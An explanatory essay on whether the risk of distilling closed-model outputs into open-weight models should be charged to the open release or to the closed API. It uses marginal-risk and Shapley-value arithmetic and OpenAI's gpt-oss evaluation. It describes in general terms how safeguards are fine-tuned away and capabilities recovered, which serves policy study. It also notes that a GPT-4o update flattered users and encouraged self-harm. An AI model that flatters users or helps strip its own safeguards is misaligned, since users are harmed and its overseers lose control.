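# Whether distillation risk belongs to the open-weight release or to the closed model's API

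## The two models and the training step that joins them

Distillation is the training of one AI model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Developers routinely use it for harmless purposes, mostly to give a cheap model some of the skill of an expensive one. But a model that anyone can download may be harmless when its developer releases it and become dangerous only after someone trains it further on the answers of a stronger model that another company keeps private. The danger then comes from both the release of the first model and the paid access to the second, and people disagree about which developer should be held responsible.

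In a simple example, one company publishes a model that gives unworkable instructions when asked for help with a hazardous task. Another company runs a stronger model that could do the task but refuses. An outsider buys several thousand answers to questions the stronger model will answer, then trains the downloaded model on them. The downloaded model gains some of the stronger model's general skill. It can now do the hazardous task, and it does not refuse, because the outsider had no reason to leave a refusal in place. Neither company ever offered the public a model that would perform the task. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory version of this process that recovered about 40% of the gap in hazardous capability between a downloadable model and an unrestricted frontier model, meaning one of the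 most capable of its time.

In this dispute, the downloadable model is called the base model, the stronger one the teacher, the outsider the distiller, and the resulting model the distilled model.

### Open weights, closed models and safeguards

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine what text it produces in response to any input text. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose developer provides the complete weights, a description of the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives Meta's Llama 4 and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as examples. People often call such models "open source", but that term properly applies only to models whose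 developers also publish the training data and code.

The developer of a closed model keeps its parameters. Outsiders use the model through a chat application or an API (application programming interface), a paid connection that lets a customer's software send many thousands of requests and collect the outputs. "Closed" describes only where the parameters are, so a closed model may still have a billion users, and some developers let customers adjust a private version of the model through the API.

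For safety, the two kinds of model differ in who controls the safeguards, the measures that stop a model from being used for harm. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), closed developers typically combine three safeguards: they train the model to refuse certain requests, run classifiers that screen for dangerous content, and enforce rules of use against customers who break them. These work because every request passes through machines that the developer or a partner controls. An open-weight developer has no such checkpoint. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, anyone can alter a copy without oversight, quickly and cheaply remove the safeguards trained into it, and switch off any filter packaged with it. The developer can slow the model's spread by halting downloads, but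 can't take back the copies already made.

Developers can filter hazardous material out of the training data so that the model never learns much about it, and this is more robust than other open-weight safeguards. The base model might therefore fail in the plain case because its developer filtered the data, rather than because the model is weak. Distillation threatens this safeguard most directly, since the distiller adds back some of the skill that the developer left out.

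This is done through fine-tuning. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, divides model development into two phases. In pre-training, the model acquires broad knowledge by learning to predict what comes next in enormous quantities of text, much of it from the public internet. In post-training, the developer refines the model, for example by having it imitate particularly good solutions to problems. Fine-tuning is further training of this kind on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Only the developer, or customers on the developer's terms, can fine-tune a closed model, while anyone with the hardware can fine-tune an open-weight model on any examples they choose.

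### Distillation in the strict and the loose sense

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) introduced the word "distillation" in a narrower sense, for compressing a large network into a small one that would take less computation to run. A network that recognizes handwritten digits gives a probability to every digit from 0 to 9, and the small probabilities carry information. One handwritten 2 might get a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7, while for another 2 the figures are reversed. Those ratios show which 2s look like 3s and which look like 7s, information that the label "2" omits.

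Strict distillation therefore trains the small model to match the teacher's whole set of probabilities. For an input $x$ and possible outputs $k$, training minimizes

$$L = -\sum_{k} q(k \mid x)\,\log p(k \mid x)$$

where $q$ is the teacher's probability for each output and $p$ is the small model's. The sum is smallest when the two agree. Ordinary training uses the same formula, with $q$ set to 1 for the correct answer and 0 for everything else. On the digit task a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained in the normal way, 146. The same small network made 74 when it also had to match the large network's probabilities.

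Hinton and his colleagues removed every 3 from the examples they used for the transfer. After they corrected one bias setting, the small network still recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned about 3s from the probabilities the teacher assigned to images of other digits. A distilled model can therefore learn to do things its training examples don't show, at least when the teacher's full probabilities are available.

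The step towards present practice came from machine translation. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, wanted the small model to match the teacher over whole sentences and not just word by word. The number of possible sentences is far too large to sum over, so they replaced the teacher's entire distribution with one sentence $\hat{y}$, the best that a search through the teacher's outputs could find. The quantity to minimize then shrinks to

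$$L \approx -\log p(\hat{y} \mid x)$$

which is ordinary training on a dataset that the teacher happens to have written. This looks like a crude substitute. For German and English, the chosen sentence held on average only 1.3% of the teacher's probability. Yet their best small model ran ten times faster than the teacher with little loss in quality.

Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) explains that matching a teacher's probabilities requires access to the model's internals, while training on its generated text works even if the model is a black box, as an API is for most purposes. The dispute over open weights and APIs therefore concerns "distillation" in the loose sense of training on a model's text. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls this usage an abuse of terminology, with some justification, but it has become the common one. It has also broadened. Sokhansanj's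 *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (2026) includes using a strong model to grade a weaker one's attempts, and training on reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a model produces before its final answer. Closed developers usually hide the full traces because they are such good training material. Sokhansanj finds no evidence that distillers have obtained complete hidden traces or the teacher's probabilities.

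### Authorized and adversarial distillation

Closed developers object to some kinds of distillation and sell others. The usual terms for the difference come from *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers. Authorized distillation takes place inside a company, or with an openly released teacher whose license permits it. In adversarial distillation, malicious actors who see only the teacher's outputs use them to copy its capabilities, often through covert or indirect access and often in breach of the developer's terms. The Forum's safety concern is that they copy the capabilities without the safety measures.

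CNAS defines adversarial distillation more narrowly. The distillation must be at scale, rely on unauthorized access to American systems, and serve a foreign adversary or an entity under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction or direction. This definition suits a paper about national security, but it excludes the distiller in the plain case if he is an American who acts alone and pays for access.

Some distillation is clearly permitted. CNAS notes that OpenAI offers business customers tools for making custom-trained versions of its models. OpenRouter's *AI Models That Allow Distillation and Training* lists models whose terms expressly let users train on their outputs. Models from DeepSeek and the Kimi series from Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, are among the most used on the list. Permission is less clear for much ordinary practice. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Nathan Lambert,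 a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, observes that the terms of the Claude and GPT services generally forbid using the services to build competing language models, but that the companies have mostly not enforced this. When a lawyer for OpenAI asked Elon Musk in court whether his company xAI had distilled from OpenAI, Musk eventually answered "Partly."

Neither definition sorts distilled models by how dangerous they are. A customer with full permission can end up with a model that refuses nothing, and training a better PDF converter endangers nobody even if it breaks the terms of service. The missing safeguards that worry the Forum result from the distiller's choice of training data, whether or not the distiller has a license.

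### Who distils, and when

Much of the confusion in the debate comes from running together cases in which different people do the training at different times.

In the simplest case, a third party trains an already released open-weight model on a closed model's outputs. This is common and usually benign. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with a smaller OpenAI model, and using the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to further train Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-72B. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports the project, drawing on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents. Interfaze's *Qwen3.6 35B A3B Claude 4.7 Opus Reasoning Distilled* page reproduces the model card for a more recent example, in which someone fine-tuned a newer Qwen model on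 roughly 8,000 samples of reasoning from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The stated goal was to put Claude-style reasoning into a model that an individual can run.

In a different case, the open developer itself distils before the release. Most of the public quarrel of 2026 is about this case. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of it in February, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). In September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory against six Chinese companies, which Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) lists as those three plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. OpenAI also accused Moonshot on September 30, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026). When the developer does the distilling, whatever the teacher contributed is already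 in the model on the day of release, so the developer can test for it beforehand and decide not to publish.

The teacher in distillation can itself be a distilled model. CNAS warns that once one Chinese developer has distilled an American model's capabilities, others can freely distil from that developer's model. Lambert describes Nvidia's latest Nemotron models as distilled in large part from Chinese open-weight models. If those Chinese models were distilled partly from Claude or GPT, Nvidia has obtained some of the American models' capabilities through a Chinese release, possibly without breaking anyone's terms. Lambert also gives an example that is harder to classify. A developer uses a GPT API to produce the first batch of data for a small model that turns PDFs into clean text, runs that small model to produce much more data, and trains a new model from scratch on the result. Lambert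 asks, "Is this final model distilled from GPT?", and there is no obvious answer.

Responsibility is easiest to separate when distillation happens after release, because three separate parties publish the weights, sell the closed model's outputs, and do the training. When the open developer distils before release, it is natural to hold that developer responsible for the whole, but this does very little to settle how to divide the danger between publishing weights and selling outputs. When the closed model's outputs reach the open model indirectly, their contribution may be real but too faint to trace. Remedies also do not carry over neatly from one case to another. Breaking up the networks of false accounts behind an industrial campaign would do little about a hobbyist with 8,000 samples.

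### Cause, blame and duty

The question is who should be held responsible for the danger that distillation adds, and who should have to safeguard against it. Policy writers call this added danger marginal risk, meaning the expected harm an action adds to what would have happened without it. That question combines at least three, although people often argue as if it were one with a single answer.

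Causal contribution is the difference each party made. In the simple case, this particular distilled model would not exist without any one of the base model, the teacher's answers and the training. All three parties therefore contributed, including any who acted with perfect care. How much each contributed depends on what would have happened otherwise, for instance, whether the distiller could have used another equally good base model.

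Blame depends on what a party knew, intended and could have foreseen, and on which rules it broke. If the distiller wanted a weapon and neither company suspected it, most people would put nearly all the blame on him. Much of the 2026 quarrel is about blame. AsiaOne reports that at meetings in Chengdu in July, US Commerce Department officials warned Chinese regulators that collecting American models' outputs could in some cases amount to intellectual-property theft, and the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique. Lambert's complaint is also about blame. He wants people to call the conduct of a few Chinese labs jailbreaking or abuse, because he thinks the wrong lies in how they got the outputs, not in the training that followed. He may well be right, but a distilled model would be just as dangerous if its maker had paid full price for the outputs under his own name.

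Someone who has done nothing wrong can still have a duty to prevent harm. Drug makers fit child-resistant caps, even though the careless person is the parent who leaves the bottle out, because the caps are cheap and work in every household. Who should have the duty depends on practical questions: who can foresee the harm, who can stop it, and how much stopping it would burden everyone else.

Much of the persuasiveness of the positions on open weights and APIs comes from shifting between questions of blame, causal contribution and danger. A defender of open release can correctly say that the distiller is to blame without showing that the release added no danger. A closed developer can show that its model refused every hazardous request. That is a good defense against blame, but it doesn't change how much the answers it did sell contributed to the outcome. Anthropic argues that models built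 through illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards, and that the risk multiplies if someone then releases them openly. This argument is about danger, but the word "illicit" also implies blame, and permitted distillation can lose safeguards in the same way. Sokhansanj separates these questions more clearly than most. He argues that distillation is not theft under current American law, and treats whether it meaningfully improves dangerous capabilities or helps remove safeguards as a separate, open question.

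Even when people agree that the closed side has a duty, it may be unclear which company holds it. Amazon and other cloud companies resell access to closed models. CNAS explains that when a customer uses Claude through Amazon's service, the request goes to Amazon, which promises customers not to share their inputs and outputs with the model's developer. Anthropic may then see little or nothing of a distiller's activity. Amazon can see it but has less to lose if the distiller succeeds.

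## How marginal risk is counted, and why the count can charge either side

Marginal risk puts a number on a party's causal contribution. Let $v(S)$ be the expected harm in a world where the actors in the set $S$ have acted and nobody else has. (Expected harm is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, added up.) The marginal risk of a further actor $i$ is

$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$$

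or the harm with that actor minus the harm without. The set $S$ is the baseline. Nothing in the formula fixes who belongs in it, and for distillation the answer depends heavily on that choice.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) made marginal risk prominent in the argument over open models. Kapoor and colleagues objected to evidence such as demonstrations that an open language model could give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, when the same information was on the public internet. They wanted analysts to name the threat and the attacker, describe the existing risk and defenses, and only then ask what open models added and how easily defenders could adapt. They found six of seven earlier misuse studies incomplete by this standard. In their own trial of the method, they judged the marginal risk low for automated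 tools that search for software flaws, because attackers had used such tools for years, but considerable for faked sexual images of real people, because anyone could tune an open image model to a particular victim. Both judgments describe the models of early 2024.

In that debate, the closed model was mainly another way to do the same damage. If a fraudster can already get phishing emails from a closed model, an open one adds little. Distillation reverses this because the open model can be trained on the closed model's outputs, so including the closed model in the baseline makes the open release look more dangerous. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, published more than two years after Kapoor's paper, still lists the extra risk of open-weight models compared with closed ones as unclear.

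### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up, and the units don't matter. With neither model available, the harm is 0. With the open-weight release alone, it is 2, because some people misuse the base model as released. With the API alone, it is 3, because some customers get past the safeguards. With both, it is 15, because distillation becomes possible. The example assumes that somebody will do the training if both models are available.

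A critic of open release takes the API as given and calculates that the release adds 12, because it raises the harm from 3 to 15. A critic of the API takes the release as given and calculates that the API adds 13, because it raises the harm from 2 to 15. Both calculations are correct, but the two amounts sum to 25, which is more than the total harm of 15.

Combining the two models adds 10 to their separate risks of 2 and 3, for a total of 15. Each critic counts all of that 10, so the surplus is also 10. Defenders can use the same trick in reverse. If each measures only their own model in isolation, they count 2 and 3 and leave out the other 10.

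Counting the 10 twice can be correct. Someone who could stop the release would prevent 12 units of harm, and someone who could stop the API would prevent 13. Each needs only their own number to decide what to do, so the two numbers don't need to add up to 15. But reading "12 out of 15" as the release's share of the responsibility is a mistake, because the same method gives the API 13 out of 15.

### Dividing the harm with the Shapley value

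The mathematician and economist Lloyd Shapley published a rule in 1953 for dividing a joint result into shares that add up to the total. The rule adds the actors one at a time and assigns each the average of what it adds across every possible order. The example has two orders. If the release comes first, it adds 2 and the API then adds 13. If the API comes first, it adds 3 and the release then adds 12. The release's average is 7 and the API's is 8, which together make 15. Each share equals the harm that actor would do alone plus half of the 10 that they do only together.

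For any set $N$ of $n$ actors, the charge to actor $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the marginal risk defined above, and the fraction is the share of arrival orders in which exactly the actors in $S$ come before $i$. Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions: the charges sum to the total risk, actors who always add the same amount have equal charges, an actor who never adds anything has a charge of zero, and an actor's charge for two separate harms together is the sum of its charges for each.

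Now suppose a second company releases an open-weight model that suits the distiller just as well, and that having both open models creates no more risk than having either one. If one company withdraws its model, the distiller uses the other. Each release therefore has a marginal risk of 0 with everything else held fixed, while the API still adds 13.

The Shapley value also shifts risk towards the API, though less sharply. Three actors can arrive in six orders. Each release adds 2 in the two orders where it comes first, 12 in the one order where it follows the API but precedes the other release, and nothing in the remaining three. Its share is the average over the six orders, 16/6, or about 2.67. The API's share rises from 8 to about 9.67, although its developer has done nothing new.

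Adding a second closed teacher of equal quality has the opposite effect. With two APIs and one release, each API's marginal risk is 0 and the release's is 12. With two APIs and two releases, every marginal risk is 0.

| Models available | Marginal risk, each release | Marginal risk, each API | Shapley value, each release | Shapley value, each API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One release, one API | 12 | 13 | 7 | 8 |
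| Two releases, one API | 0 | 13 | 2.67 | 9.67 |
| One release, two APIs | 12 | 0 | 8.67 | 3.17 |
| Two releases, two APIs | 0 | 0 | 3.5 | 4 |

The total harm is 15 in every row. In the last row, each of the four developers can truthfully say that the distiller would have succeeded without its model.

The same problem arises in arguments about much larger dangers. In the comments on *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader imagines three developers who each have an 80% chance of building an AI capable of killing everyone and a 10% chance of making it safe. With two such developers, the chance of catastrophe is 86.4%, and a third raises it to 89.28%. The third developer's marginal risk is therefore less than three percentage points, compared with 72 points for the first developer alone.

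Real models are never perfect substitutes. One base model may have had more hazardous material filtered out of its training data, or may be too large for most distillers to train. If total harm is 15 with the best open model and would be 13 with only the second-best, the best one adds 2. So in a crowded field, the marginal risk of a developer's model will usually be small but above zero.

Marginal risk depends on whose decision is being assessed. In the last row of the table, withdrawing one release prevents no harm, but withdrawing both reduces it from 15 to 3. A company deciding about its own model can therefore count a marginal risk of 0, while a government deciding about all such models can count 12. The company may be right that its release adds nothing, but that doesn't settle what the government should do. The same applies to closed developers who point out that a distiller could buy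 from a competitor.

### What an even split leaves out

The Shapley value corrects the double counting, but using it requires a figure for the harm under every combination of models, and nobody has those figures. Laboratory studies of distillation measure how well a model performs a task. Estimating expected harm from that requires guesses about how many people would try and how many would succeed.

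The charges also depend on who counts as an actor. If one company owned both of the open models in the second row, they would count as one actor, and their combined charge would rise from 5.33 to 7. If the distiller were added to the original example of one release and one API, the extra 10 would require all three parties and be split equally among them. The charges would then be 5.33 for the release, 6.33 for the API and 3.33 for the distiller. The distiller would get the smallest charge, even though he may be the only one who intended harm, because the charges depend only on what each party's presence adds.

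For the same reason, the Shapley value can't settle who ought to act. $v$ includes neither foresight nor the difficulty of prevention. The charge against the API would be 8 whether its developer could prevent distillation with an afternoon's work or only by shutting down the service. The charge against the release would still be 7 after the weights had spread too widely for their developer to do anything about them.

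### A better teacher arrives

The Shapley value averages over all possible orders of arrival, but only one order actually happens. Suppose the open-weight release comes first, when no closed model is good enough to teach it anything dangerous. The release adds 2 to the total harm, and its developer reasonably publishes. A year later, another company opens an API to a much stronger model, and the total rises to 15. The same weights are now far more useful to someone planning harm.

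In laboratory experiments, Kaunismaa and colleagues found that training on a closed model's answers helped more when the closed model was more capable. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) raise the same concern in general terms in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the Chinese developer Z.AI wrote with the safety organization Concordia AI. They observe that changes in a model's surroundings can greatly alter its risk while its capabilities stay the same.

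If each developer counts marginal risk on the day it launches and the release comes first, the release is assigned 2 and the API 13. If the API comes first, it is assigned 3 and the release 12. This method is attractive because it uses what each developer could observe at the time and the two figures sum to 15. But it always assigns the added risk from combining the two to whichever launches last, which gives an open developer a reason to publish quickly, before a better teacher model appears.

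Counting from today's world suits the API better than the release. The closed developer decides each day whether to keep selling outputs and on what terms, so it can still act on the count. Stopping now would prevent at most 13, because closing an API doesn't delete the answers customers have already collected or the models they have already trained. For the release, today's figure of 12 is a reduction nobody can achieve, because the weights can't be recalled.

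The third option is to count over the foreseeable future. An open developer can't name next year's best closed model but can be fairly sure there will be one. Suppose it estimates an 80% chance that a capable teacher will arrive while people still use its weights. If the release adds a harm of 2 without that teacher and 12 with it, the expected added harm is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 12, or 10, whereas a count based only on launch-day conditions would give 2.

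Looking ahead can also lower the estimate of marginal risk. *Open Technical Problems* cites research that puts open-weight models only 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. By the time a much stronger teacher is available, there may well be a better base model to train, in which case the old release would add little. A forecast should include both the future teachers that would make a release more dangerous and the future rivals that would make it redundant, since counting only the rivals understates the risk.

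Counting rivals at all also raises a moral objection. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that if companies take into account the systems they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. The LessWrong post argues that if a laboratory's poor security gives it a 1% chance each month of causing a pandemic, that risk does not become acceptable when a second laboratory turns out to be just as careless.

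The foreseeable future still seems the right baseline for deciding whether to release weights, because that one decision covers the whole life of the weights. It is also the hardest baseline to apply, since it depends on a forecast of other companies' products. Tse and colleagues respond to the loss of control after release by setting the capability levels that trigger concern more conservatively for open-weight models than for closed ones, which leaves some margin for the forecast to be wrong. It is fairer to assign blame based on what a developer could have foreseen when it acted.

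Current practice is much less orderly than this. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* lists several possible baselines, including human performance, the state of the world at some earlier date and a company's own previous model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that developers use different baselines, and that some compare their models with competitors' models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, which excludes modern AI and might use the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline, which includes the most dangerous models already available. It warns that under the more permissive post-AI baseline, each new model can look safe while the total danger becomes unacceptable, a problem Ziosi and colleagues also describe.

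With distillation, a "post-AI" baseline doesn't necessarily make a release look less risky. In the invented example, the same open release has a marginal risk of 2 in a world without other models, 12 once the API exists, and 0 once there is also an equivalent open model. A company that reports "low marginal risk" without stating its baseline therefore tells the public very little.

### How OpenAI counted the risk of gpt-oss

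OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on August 5, 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) addresses two questions about the release. The first concerns an absolute limit, which is whether an attacker could fine-tune the model until it reached "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cyberattacks. "High" is a threshold in OpenAI's safety policy, and for biology it means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere. The second question concerns marginal risk, which is whether the release would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology.

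*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI simulated an attacker misusing an open-weight model. The assumed attacker had expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch. The researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for producing the desired kind of output. They first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests until it refused almost no unsafe requests. Then they trained one version on biology problems with access to a web browser, and another on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a computer system to find a hidden piece of text.

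Wallace and colleagues compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had already judged to be below High, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. On the company's own biology tests, the maliciously trained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and lost on the rest. It was generally the strongest of the open models, but often only by a little. In tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than R1-0528 with browsing. The cyber training barely helped, and no version of the model beat o3. They concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier.

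OpenAI's comparison probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for harm but tested the rival open models as released, so it underestimated what an attacker could do with them.

Distillation played only a small part. For the biology training, the team had o3 plant errors in laboratory protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them, so the closed model supplied problems more than answers. For part of the cyber training, the team used something closer to ordinary distillation, training gpt-oss to imitate successful solutions from an internal precursor to o3. This brought no improvement, even when gpt-oss first rephrased the solutions.

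This negative result is real but narrow. On professional-level challenges, the cyber-trained gpt-oss was already within three percentage points of o3, so training on outputs from a precursor to o3 probably couldn't improve it much. By then OpenAI was treating a newer closed product, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology, but Wallace and colleagues don't report training gpt-oss on its outputs. The study mostly used o3 as a baseline for what an attacker could already get from a closed model by tricking it or by breaking a harmful request into harmless pieces, and hardly used closed models as a source of training data. It therefore gives a fairly good estimate of what gpt-oss added in August 2025, but much less evidence about what the same weights might do after training on a later model's outputs.

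Outside reviewers did not fill that gap. METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations, nine of which OpenAI adopted (METR, 2025). OpenAI had asked only for suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days. It did not ask METR to judge whether releasing the weights was a good idea, or to consider actors with more resources than the assumed attacker. METR's example of such an actor is a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own purposes and then publishes the improved weights for others to build on.

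The baseline also changed during OpenAI's assessment. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528, and SecureBio found the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally better. After Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot released Kimi K2, OpenAI added both to the comparison, and gpt-oss's lead mostly disappeared. Like the second open release in the invented example, these releases lowered gpt-oss's marginal risk without changing its capabilities.

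Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, object that OpenAI's approach rests on "a moving target", uses internal frameworks and lacks external oversight. The last complaint goes a little too far, since METR and SecureBio reviewed the work, though neither had any power over the decision. The first is right, because each new release raises the level against which the next company measures itself. Within weeks, Özcan and colleagues write, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability without publishing comparable tests.

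Wallace and colleagues advise developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk, since a series of releases could bring open models to High capability without any single release making a clear jump. Older industries often start from absolute risk. Ziosi and colleagues cite the American aviation standard, under which failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours, however dangerous other aircraft in service are. OpenAI's nearest equivalent was its High capability threshold, and the company concluded that gpt-oss stayed below it. But METR reported that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for High, so outsiders can't tell how much capability a stronger teacher would have to add for the model to reach it.

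## The case for charging the open-weight release

Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI retrained it to be harmful as a test, and so accepted that a developer should consider what other people might do with the weights as well as how the model behaves at release. The case for assigning distillation risk to the open-weight release applies the same reasoning. Whoever publishes weights permanently gives up control of them, knows that strangers will retrain them, and can expect some to do so using a stronger model's outputs. The publisher should therefore be responsible for what the weights can become after retraining.

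Making a developer "answer for" the weights can mean imposing either a testing duty or open-ended liability. Under a testing duty, the developer must find out before release what a determined outsider could turn the model into, and withhold it if the result is too dangerous. Under open-ended liability, the developer is responsible for whatever anyone later builds from the weights, whichever teacher model they use. Published proposals mostly resemble the testing duty, but the arguments for them are often broad enough to justify open-ended liability.

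### Irreversibility

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. If testers had found a similar fault in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could have published a corrected version but couldn't have made anyone use it.

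Removing a model from sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub is a significant barrier to many casual wrongdoers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Motivated wrongdoers can still find a copy that somebody saved or posted elsewhere, and anyone prepared to collect thousands of answers and retrain a model is presumably motivated.

Tse and colleagues describe release as one-directional because a company can open a closed model at any time but can never close an open one. Waiting is therefore valuable, since a developer who waits and finds the model harmless has only delayed its benefits, while one who releases it and then finds it dangerous can do little about it. Distillation makes waiting more valuable because the developer would learn how strong next year's teacher models are. It also gives the developer a reason to keep waiting indefinitely, because another teacher model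 will always be coming.

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter defending open weights whose signatories include Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, grants that developers can't control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. The disagreement is over who bears the burden of proof. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) places it on the developer, who should open a model only when there is credible evidence that its risks are manageable. The paper adds that the lack of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety.

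Dries Buytaert, who founded the web-publishing project Drupal and supports open weights, puts the burden of proof on the government. In *Responsibility follows control* (2026), he calls irreversibility the strongest argument for restriction. But he would block a release only on clear evidence that it would make mass-casualty or comparable harm much easier than existing tools do, including closed models, and that blocking it would reduce the danger rather than just move access to another country.

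Irreversibility makes a mistake more damaging, even though it doesn't make harm more likely, and that is a good reason to test before publishing. Buytaert's standard is sensible for a government ban but too lax for the developer's own decision, because clear evidence that a distilled model is dangerous will usually arrive after the weights are out.

### Use without oversight

A closed developer can notice a customer's suspicious requests and close the account. An open-weight developer has only indirect signs of misuse. Tse and colleagues list abuse of comparable closed services, modified versions posted publicly, and warnings shared between companies. Someone running a copy privately on their own machine produces none of these signs.

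They also divide users into four groups, from ordinary people with off-the-shelf tools to well-resourced actors whose expertise, data and computing power match a developer's. A release reaches all four at once, and the stronger groups can help the weaker, as when a professional team removes the safeguards and posts the result for ordinary users to download. Distillation works the same way, since only one distiller has to train a model and publish it. The largest open models spread somewhat less easily because even running them takes substantial computing power.

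The signatories of the industry letter reply that closed models can also be breached, misused, or fail in ways outsiders can't detect. That is a fair criticism of closed developers, but it doesn't make open models easier to watch. A better reply is that the distiller has to send many requests to the closed model's API, where its developer or a cloud reseller has a chance to notice. Lack of oversight is therefore a strong argument against the release when people misuse the finished distilled model, but a much weaker one when someone is collecting the data to make it.

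### Hidden skills and added skills

Anyone who has the weights can train away a model's refusals. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured the effect of removing safeguards in two model families from 2024, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They define the safety gap as the difference between a model's ability to give dangerous help with its safeguards and without them, and found that the gap widened as the models got larger. Larger models generally know more, so removing their refusals exposes more dangerous knowledge. *Open Technical Problems* concludes that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can only hope to make this difficult.

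For skills the model already has, this argument is decisive. A developer who covers a dangerous skill with a refusal has released the skill.

Distillation can also add a skill that the open model lacked. The open developer can then reply that the model it released did not have the dangerous capability. This answers the accusation that it published a dangerous model, but it does not remove the developer's duty to test what the weights make possible.

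The reply is also rarely fully true. A few thousand answers from a teacher are useful only because the base model already learned a lot about language, science and programming in pre-training. A developer that filtered hazardous material out of the pre-training data can fairly say that the distiller put back something the developer had left out. A developer that relied on refusals can't say this with much confidence, because the teacher's answers may only have brought out knowledge the model already had.

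### Greenblatt's estimate of the deaths

In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, estimated that open-weight models would cause roughly 100,000 deaths a year in expectation once they could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He was very uncertain about this number. Most of the expected deaths come from a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he estimated killed around 30 million people. He thought these models would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points.

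An increase of exactly 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths. To reach 100,000, the increase would have to be about 0.33 points, or some of the possible pandemics much deadlier than COVID-19. Greenblatt expects rare, extreme events to account for much of the total, and he says the estimate depends heavily on how many bioterrorists are at least slightly competent, which nobody knows.

Who is responsible depends more on the baseline than on the arithmetic. Greenblatt compared a world with these open models to one in which nobody releases them and closed models have high-quality safeguards against helping with bioweapons. Because he assumed that closed models add almost no harm, the comparison attributes nearly all of it to the release. That was reasonable for his purpose of judging the release of weights that are already dangerous. But the dispute over distillation is partly about how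 safe closed models are. If their safeguards sometimes fail, some of the 100,000 deaths would happen without any open release. And even a closed model that refuses every question about weapons can be used as a teacher for distillation.

Greenblatt's comments on gpt-oss a few months later show how much the estimate can vary. He guessed that its release would cause about 2,000 deaths from bioterrorism in expectation. He put the chance that the model had reached OpenAI's High threshold at only about 25%. He also said that his estimate of deaths would be higher if OpenAI were the only company releasing such models, or if the others were always at least as careful.

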